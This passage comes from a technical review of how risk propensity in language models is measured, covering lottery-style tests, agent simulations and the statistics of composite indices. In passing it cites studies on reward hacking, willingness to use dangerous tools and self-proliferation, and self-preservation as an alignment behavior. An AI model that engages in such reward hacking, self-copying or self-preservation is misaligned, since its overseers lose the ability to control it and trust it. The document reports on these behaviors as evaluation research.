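Another problem is that estimates near either end of the scale are less trustworthy than those near the middle. One question offers a researcher a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75.2% chance of $515. GPT-4.1 gave it the band [−1, 3], since even an extremely cautious researcher would take the $500. But the formula treats 3 as a point where success drops to about half, so it gives a model at +3 only a 54% chance of taking the $500.

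### Prompted levels and unprompted defaults

The team also gave each model seven system prompts, ranging from an absolute preference for the largest possible gain to an absolute preference for certainty. The correlation between the prompted level and the estimated propensity was at least 0.90 for 11 of the 12 models and 0.41 for the other, a small Qwen reasoning model.

These correlations show that the method detects large changes in behavior, but they are evidence that the model responds to instructions, not that it has a stable default risk propensity. The prompts left little room for interpretation. The instruction for strong risk aversion was to choose the safer option unless the risky one had a massive advantage, such as more than twice the expected payoff.

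The formula fitted the models' default behavior much less well. A pseudo-R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 usually means the formula does no better than assuming the same success rate for every question. Without a system prompt, the pseudo-R² was 0.12 or lower for 11 of the 12 models, including −0.03 for GPT-4o and 0.07 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A low value can simply reflect a nearly neutral model, which answers most questions correctly and leaves little variation for the formula to account for.

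However, some of the estimates are hard to believe. GPT-4o and o1 both had an estimate of exactly −1.34, with the same poor fit, and both had the same result again when the prompt told them to have no preference about risk. These four identical results are more likely to come from the fitting procedure, or from nearly identical answers, than from a shared risk preference.

Llama 3.2 had a better fit, at 0.46, but its default estimate of −2.79 was far more risk-seeking than its estimate of −0.27 under a prompt to pursue the maximum possible gain. Under a prompt to have no preference, the estimate was 1.33. The probabilities in the table are therefore better read as an illustration of the formula than as findings about the three models.

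### Predicting success on new questions

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether propensities improve prediction by training classifiers to predict which questions a model would answer correctly. The baseline classifier used 18 ratings of how much each question demands of capabilities such as logical reasoning and knowledge. Another classifier also used the question's propensity bands. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. A classifier that guesses at random would be expected to score 0.5.

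The most targeted test concerned ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions beyond one's knowledge. It used 360 questions with supporting passages, and prompts that made models more or less willing to overclaim. Half the passages didn't contain the answer. Adding the band for this propensity raised the average AUROC by just under 0.02. The increase is evidence that propensities can matter, but overclaiming knowledge is different from accepting a gamble.

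A broader test used six existing benchmarks, including SAT and LSAT questions, and added bands for risk aversion, extraversion and ultracrepidarianism together. Ultracrepidarianism is the habit of giving opinions on subjects outside one's knowledge.

| How the classifier was tested | Average gain in AUROC | p | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same benchmarks | 0.0015 | 0.38 | 8 of 12 |
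| A benchmark left out of training | 0.019 | 0.0068 | 10 of 12 |

The gain on unseen benchmarks is the more useful result, since models also face unfamiliar questions in deployment. But it is small, at about two more correct rankings per 100 pairs. Because the team added all three propensities at once, it is unclear how much of the gain, if any, came from the risk bands.

A more basic limitation is that the classifiers used the bands of the questions, not the model's estimated θ. The results show that these bands help predict where a model will fail, but not that a model with a high risk-aversion score will be cautious elsewhere. A direct test would use the formula to predict each model's successes on new questions from its θ on the 350 risk questions and the band of each new question, then compare the predicted successes with the actual ones.

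### A battery of 28 propensities

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from four propensities to 28, including risk aversion, altruism and need for power. Experts wrote the rubrics, and GPT-4o used them to generate 8,376 questions set in high-risk contexts such as financial advice and cybersecurity. Each question is meant to separate two neighboring levels, such as neutral and mildly risk-averse.

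As a check on the questions, GPT-5.1 assigned each one a band without seeing the intended band. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. A one-level difference can matter a good deal. In the earlier example, moving the upper limit from 1 to 2 raises DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's predicted chance of success from 49% to 83%.

Agreement was worst on questions meant to separate a neutral model from a mildly biased one. Only about 8% of the bands matched exactly on these questions, compared with more than half on questions meant to separate strong bias from extreme bias. Many of the newest models are close to neutral on simple gambles, so the battery may not reliably distinguish them.

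Even perfect agreement would only show that two language models apply the same rubric in the same way. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the bands and that their check does not estimate any AI system's propensity. For now, the battery is a source of questions for future criterion tests. Each question can detect bias in only one direction, because every intended band extends to one end of the scale.

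### From simple gambles to realistic decisions

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 put language models in gambling, trading or business simulations, but very few compare a model's behavior there with its score on a separate risk task. Ouyang and colleagues looked at whether the caution produced by alignment training carried over to economic forecasts. Forecasting is closer to real use than answering lottery questions, but it still doesn't involve acting as an agent. Mikaelson and colleagues present their risk profiles as a way to predict models' behavior, but they warn that answers to lottery questions may not predict what models do as agents. They leave it to future research to test whether the profiles predict reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) or violations of safety rules.

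The researchers' own results give reasons for doubt. In one experiment, models chose between a gamble and a guaranteed number of tokens for themselves, another AI or a human. A risk-neutral model would score about 9.5 tokens, and lower scores mean more caution.

| Model | For itself | For another AI | For a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.10 |
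| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 9.48 | 7.98 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 9.18 | 7.76 |

Kimi K3 was risk-neutral with its own tokens but cautious when advising a client, so a test that used only its own tokens would not have predicted that caution. Telling the models that the human's tokens were worth $10 each made Gemini 3.8 Flash even more cautious, by 0.67 tokens, but had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Mikaelson and colleagues also wrote 13 realistic scenarios, each with a sure outcome and a gamble with even odds. Most models were close to risk-neutral in most scenarios, as expected from the token gambles, but Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. In one, it could choose to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble with even odds of 80 or 10. It chose 14, explaining that it didn't value independence for its own sake and that oversight could catch its errors.

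GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were risk-neutral or nearly so in the token gambles, but strongly risk-averse in the scenario that a bank would care about most. In that scenario, a teachers' pension fund had to choose between a fund with a certain return and one that would return either 12% or 2% a year, with equal chances. A bank that relied on a small test with tokens would therefore have wrongly predicted how the models would behave in the pension scenario.

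### Agents in simulations

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) includes an investment game that could be used to test whether a lottery score predicts behavior in another task. In each round, the model can leave safely or choose among three risky options. Each risky option loses 10% of the investment on average, so a preference among them reflects an attitude to variance. But the menu order for open-weight models was the reverse of the order for models accessed through an API, so a habit of picking high or low numbers could distort comparisons between the two groups.

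In *A New Behavioral Experimental Paradigm*, agents managed inventories under prompts that gave them different attitudes to risk. Risk-averse agents tended to hold as much stock as possible. The default, risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents did not differ significantly in how strongly they focused on profit. A prompted attitude can therefore change one business decision while having little effect on another. Because the attitudes came from prompts, the experiment doesn't show whether a model's default risk attitude, measured without such a prompt, would predict its behavior.

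*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* comes closer to a successful prediction, because six models ranked in the same order on its medical and investment tasks. But both tasks were simulations, built by the same team and scored with the same method.

Poker provides the most detailed record of how models take risks over many decisions. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* had six models each play 30 sessions of 100 hands against copies of themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose to enter about 18% to 23% of hands, while GPT-5.4 chose to enter about 45%. These differences were larger than the variation between sessions of the same model.

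The researchers then seated the six models at the same table. Four kept roughly the same habits, while GPT-5.4 entered even more hands and Gemini even fewer. Behavior against one set of opponents therefore predicted behavior against another fairly well, although the game and the prompt were the same. Boldness also affected how many hands a model won. GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands at the mixed table and Gemini won 8%, whereas every model had won about 17% against its own copies. This doesn't necessarily mean GPT-5.4 won more money, since its average gain per winning hand fell from 413 chips to 130.

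The study did not compare these habits with lottery or questionnaire scores. Its game logs are public, though, so another team could give the same six models a balanced price list and test whether the score predicts how often they enter a hand. The team would need to account for poker skill. With only six models, the rank correlation would also have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a moderate relationship would go undetected.

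## Combining several measures into one index

Averaging a model's scores on several risk tasks can make the result more reliable, because random errors in the separate tasks partly cancel out. It can also hide the most important problem, since a model that is reckless with clients' money and timid about repairing a server could have a neutral average.

### Common causes and chosen parts

A reflective index estimates a common cause of the scores it combines. For example, if a general willingness to take risks makes a model turn more cards, pump a simulated balloon more times and choose riskier lotteries, all three scores are imperfect measures of that willingness.

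A formative index adds up parts that someone has chosen. For example, a bank might define trading risk as a mix of large positions in single stocks, borrowed money and trades placed without a check, even if these habits have no common cause. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) uses causal direction to distinguish formative indices, whose indicators make up the trait, from reflective indices, whose indicators are caused by the underlying trait.

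Evidence for a common-cause index should show that its parts correlate and that dropping one makes the index noisier without changing what it measures. A formative index doesn't need correlated parts, but its designer has to justify the choice of parts and their weights.

The United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, the running example in the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), shows why the difference matters. The index combines eight indicators, including patents, telephones and the share of exports that are medium- or high-technology products. For 23 countries, Cronbach's alpha is 0.70, and it would rise to 0.77 without exports. That would be a good reason to drop exports from a common-cause index. But the index's designers counted exports as part of technological achievement, so dropping them would change what the index measures.

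### How many tasks a common-cause index needs

If k measures have an average correlation of r with each other, the reliability of their total is

k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

This is the formula for standardized alpha, with whole tasks in place of test items. It estimates how closely the index would agree with another index built from equally good tasks of the same kind. The Basel-Berlin study used nine behavioral scores with an average correlation of 0.08, so their total has a reliability of

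(9 × 0.08) / (1 + 8 × 0.08) = 0.72 / 1.64 = 0.44

The study's 22 self-report scores correlated at 0.20, which gives their index a reliability of 4.4/5.2 = 0.85. Part of their advantage comes from there being more of them, since nine self-reports would reach only 0.69.

Solving the formula for k gives the number of measures needed for a target reliability R:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

If tasks correlate with one another at 0.08, an index needs (0.80 × 0.92)/(0.08 × 0.20) = 46 tasks to reach a reliability of 0.80. An evaluator could write 46 lotteries, but they would share features that other risk tasks lack, and Frey and colleagues gained little stability by combining lotteries.

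Adding a task can lower reliability. If a tenth task is unrelated to the other nine, the average correlation between tasks falls from 0.08 to 0.064 and the reliability from 0.44 to 0.41. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which compared scores that models from seven providers gave to the same texts, similarly concludes that combining models doesn't automatically improve reliability, so researchers have to test whether it does.

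### When a shared habit makes an index look reliable

The formula can't distinguish a shared attitude to risk from a shared habit of answering. That habit was the main source of the 0.61 average correlation that Meyer and colleagues found on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items.

Suppose nine tasks have an average correlation of 0.61 only because B is always the risky option and some models pick B more than others. The Spearman-Brown formula gives their index a reliability of 5.49/5.88 = 0.93, higher than for the 22 self-reports in people, although the index contains no information about risk. Making B the risky option in only half of each task's items (balanced keying) would remove this false agreement.

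This problem is especially likely to affect an index built from one type of measure. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was more stable within questionnaires, or within tasks, than between the two. When a questionnaire and a task agree, bias is therefore a somewhat less likely explanation, but it is still possible.

An evaluator can check an index by computing it for an imaginary respondent that ignores the questions. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safety, or Just Capability?* for R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A respondent that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. For a risk index, the evaluator could try "always B", "always the first option" and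 "always the largest number". If any of these respondents scores as unusually bold or cautious, the index needs better balancing.

### From reliability to error bars

A reliability coefficient doesn't directly show whether two models differ. For that, the evaluator needs the typical error of one score:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

The difference between two scores contains both errors. If they are independent and equally large, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, and 1.96 times that is the usual 95% limit. For an index with a standard deviation of 10 points across models, the results are:

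| Reliability | Typical error of one score | Difference needed between two models | Share of pairs that differ by that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 (nine tasks) | 7.5 | 21 | 14% |
| 0.85 (22 self-reports) | 3.9 | 11 | 45% |
| 0.93 (nine tasks with a shared habit) | 2.6 | 7 | 60% |

The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve. With a reliability of 0.44, the evaluator could separate only about one pair of models in seven. The index based on a label habit would seem to separate most pairs, but its narrow error bars would apply only to the habit, not to risk propensity.

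The limit applies to one comparison chosen in advance. Twenty identical models form 190 pairs, and about nine or ten of those pairs would exceed the limit by chance.

### Why capability scores are easier to combine

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is a common-cause index built from much more favorable data. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale, using a method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced. If C is a model's capability, D a benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, Epoch AI models the expected score as

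1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope sets how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

The case for a single scale depends on how well the benchmarks agree. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation is nearly as high, at 0.68, between benchmarks of different kinds, such as math and coding. If we use 0.73 as the average correlation in the reliability formula, just two benchmarks have a combined reliability of 0.84, about the same as the 22 self-reports about risk.

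Some of this agreement comes from the range of models tested. A model from 2019 does worse than a recent one on almost any benchmark, which raises all the correlations between benchmarks. The benchmarks may agree less on models released within a year of each other, which are the ones buyers usually choose between. Even capability may need more than one scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the statistical model to four skills, partly because some benchmarks are easy for people and hard for AI.

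Strong correlations between capability benchmarks are not evidence that scores on risk tasks will correlate, because developers try to raise every capability score but have no reason to push every risk score in one direction. *PropensityBench* (2025) found that how readily models use dangerous tools was largely unrelated to their general capability.

### Factor analysis with a few dozen models

To look for a common cause, researchers often use factor analysis, which explains the correlations between many scores by a few hidden variables. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted total with the largest variance, called the first component. If k measures all correlate at r, the first component accounts for this share of their total variance:

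(1 + (k − 1) r) / k

If every pair among nine tasks correlates at 0.08, the first principal component explains 18% of the variance in standardized scores, compared with 65% if every pair correlates at 0.61. The label habit in the earlier example would therefore produce a large first component that could be mistaken for risk propensity.

Small samples also make it hard to tell weakly correlated tasks from unrelated ones. If 24 models had random scores on nine unrelated tasks, the first component would typically explain about a quarter of the variance. That is more than the 18% it would explain in a very large sample if the tasks correlated at 0.08.

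The OECD handbook says there is no scientific answer to how many cases are enough, and lists conflicting rules of thumb. One rule requires ten cases per variable, another requires three, and a third requires at least 200 cases in total. For nine risk tasks, that means 90, 27 or 200 models. Studies of capabilities sometimes include enough models to meet the ten-per-variable rule. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used published scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. Meyer and colleagues had 56 models and still call their sample small for studying individual differences.

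Wang, Han and colleagues found that an apparent tradeoff between two benchmarks disappeared when they included more models. Among their first seven models, those that were better at recognizing harmless records on R-Judge tended to be less safe on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The rank correlation was −0.64 for those seven models but +0.02 for 18. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. When the researchers left out one developer's models at a time, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. They decided not to claim any underlying factor.

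Including models from the same family makes the effective sample even smaller than the number of models. Krakauer (2026) adds in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that models aren't random draws from a population, because developers build each one to improve on the last. On four capability benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for four models released from September 2024 on. These samples are tiny, but the drop is a reason not to assume that weights from one generation of models suit the next.

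A factor can also be real but mislabeled. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor in a large set of benchmark results seemed to reflect model size. In risk tasks, a factor labeled "risk propensity" could similarly reflect arithmetic ability, since models that calculate expected payoffs badly may make similar mistakes on every task.

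There is some evidence for general factors in models' behavior. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviors, such as honesty under pressure and accepting correction. The scores correlated at 0.54 on average, which gives a reliability of 0.98, and the paper concluded that alignment is a single construct, although self-preservation correlated negatively with the other behaviors. That conclusion is too strong for a study with fewer models than behaviors. Claude Opus 4.5 also graded all the behaviors, so a model's general style could have influenced all its grades and raised the correlations.

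*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) tests more carefully for shared structure among its alignment evaluations. The first component explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% expected by chance. The study also left out one evaluation at a time and successfully predicted its scores from a component fitted to the others, and it checked for shared structure after accounting for capability. A proposed risk factor should pass the same tests, as well as tests that leave out whole families of models.

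### Choosing weights and combining scores

Researchers who choose the parts of an index themselves don't need factor analysis, but they have to make other decisions, such as how to weight the parts. The OECD handbook sets out ten steps for building an index, from defining the concept to presenting the results, and calls weights "essentially value judgements" whichever method produces them.

Giving every task equal weight is also a judgment about how much each should count. If a battery contains six lottery tasks, a card task, a balloon task and a trading simulation, the lottery tasks get two-thirds of the weight in an equal-weight average. Weighting the four types equally would fix this, but the evaluator would still have to justify giving the balloon task as much weight as the trading simulation.

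Setting the weights statistically can make an index worse for judging safety. Principal component analysis gives little weight to a measure that doesn't correlate with the others. If models rarely delete server logs, and whether they do is unrelated to how they choose between lotteries, deletion would hardly count in the index, however much damage it does.

The evaluator must also decide whether a good score in one area can make up for a bad one in another. Suppose a bank records the share of decisions in which each model stays within the bank's risk limits:

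| | Trading | Servers | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 70% | 98% | 84% | 82.8% |
| Model Q | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% |

P has the higher ordinary average. Q is slightly ahead on the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two scores), which a low score reduces more. Weighting trading at 60% in the ordinary average also puts Q ahead, 83% to 81.2%. If the bank can't accept less than 80% in either area, it should reject P without computing an index.

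The handbook recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which the designer varies the parts, weights and scaling to see how much the ranking changes. Here the order of P and Q depends on choices that reasonable people could make differently, so the bank shouldn't report that P is safer than Q.

Evaluators often standardize each task's scores by subtracting the average across models and dividing by the standard deviation. If the index tracks models over time, adding several risk-seeking models will make an unchanged model look more cautious than before. Calculating the average and standard deviation from a fixed group of models prevents this. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) fixes its scale with two models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

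### Detecting a change within one model

A task that can't rank models may still show that one of them has changed. Suppose a group of models all make about four safe choices on a price list, and their true averages have a standard deviation of only 0.1. The evaluator runs the list often enough to reduce the typical error of each average to 0.2. The reliability is

0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.20

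The ranking is therefore mostly noise. A developer then updates one model, and its average rises from 4.0 to 5.5 safe choices. The standard error of the difference is 0.2 × √2 ≈ 0.28, so any change above about 0.55 exceeds the 95% limit. The observed change of 1.5 is almost three times that limit. Reliability was low because the models had similar scores, which doesn't make a change in one model harder to detect.

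Part of the difference between two models on the card task may come from how each reacts to that particular game. Any reaction that stays the same cancels out when we compare one model before and after an update. The 21-point limit for nine tasks includes the error from having picked these nine tasks instead of others, so it doesn't apply to changes within a model. A before-and-after comparison on fixed tasks only needs to include the error from repeating them.

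A change in a model's score on one task after an update doesn't establish a change in its general risk propensity. The update may have altered the model's arithmetic or its preference for the letter A, so the evaluator should look for the same shift in both label orders and repeat the comprehension checks.

### What each use requires

| Use | What the evaluator must show | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|
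| Ranking models | High reliability among models like those under comparison, on new wordings and in both label orders | A single task, or an index whose parts correlate |
| Detecting change between versions | Small error when a model repeats the same prompts, with the same settings and scale | Raw scores on separate tasks |
| Gating a release | A score that is accurate near the limit, and a reason for setting the limit there | Separate limits, or chosen parts with defended weights |
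| Describing a character | Agreement between different kinds of measures and over time, after removing response bias | An index with a common cause |
| Forecasting one named behavior | Accurate predictions for models or decisions not used to build the score | The best single task, or weights fitted to that behavior |

Good evidence for one use can be irrelevant to another. For example, a perfect ranking of models doesn't help with a release decision if rewording the task moves every model's score across the release limit.

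Describing a model's character is the most demanding use of an index, because calling a model "cautious" implies that it will behave similarly in untested situations. If the index is only used to forecast one behavior, the measures in it don't have to agree with each other.

### One index, a profile or fitted weights

A profile reports each score separately, which suits models whose attitude to risk depends on the setting. In PropensityBench, models were consistently more willing to use dangerous tools in cybersecurity and self-proliferation (copying or spreading themselves) than in other areas, which is a reason to expect such dependence. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Grok 4 ranked first of six for boldness in one task and last in the other two, so its average rank of 4.3 does not reflect its rank in any of them. The study also calculated the standard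 deviation of models' ranks across tasks, which is simple to report beside any index.

A profile can mislead because each score has its own error and readers tend to notice the extremes. If a model is average on nine tasks with independent errors, there is still a 37% chance that at least one score will fall outside its 95% range. Evaluators should therefore give an interval for every score and rerun any task that gives a surprising score before drawing attention to it.

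Fitted weights are the best option when there is one behavior to predict and enough data about it. The evaluator uses regression to find the combination of scores that best predicts, say, the share of trades that break a bank's rules. Tasks that disagree can be an advantage here. If k measures each correlate at v with the outcome and at r with each other, their equally weighted total correlates with the outcome at

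v√k / √(1 + (k − 1) r)

An index of nine tasks that each correlate with an outcome at 0.20 would correlate with that outcome at 0.47 if the tasks correlated with each other at 0.08, but at only 0.25 if they correlated with each other at 0.61. The first index would have a reliability of 0.44 and the second 0.93. The less reliable index would predict the outcome much better because each of its tasks adds more new information.

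A combined index is useful only if its tasks predict behavior outside the tasks. Among people tested in Basel and Berlin, scores on nine behavioral tasks had an average correlation of only 0.03 with counts of risky acts, so the total of all nine scores would correlate with those counts at about 0.07. The total of the 22 self-reports, which had an average correlation of 0.13, would correlate at 0.27.

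Fitting the weights to an outcome can improve on an equal-weight total, but it needs far more models than most evaluators have. With 20 models and nine meaningless scores, a regression would explain 9/19 (47%) of the variance in the outcome on average by chance. The evaluator should test the fitted weights on models from families that weren't used to fit them, and check that they predict the outcome better than equal weights. If there are too few models for that test, equal weights are safer.
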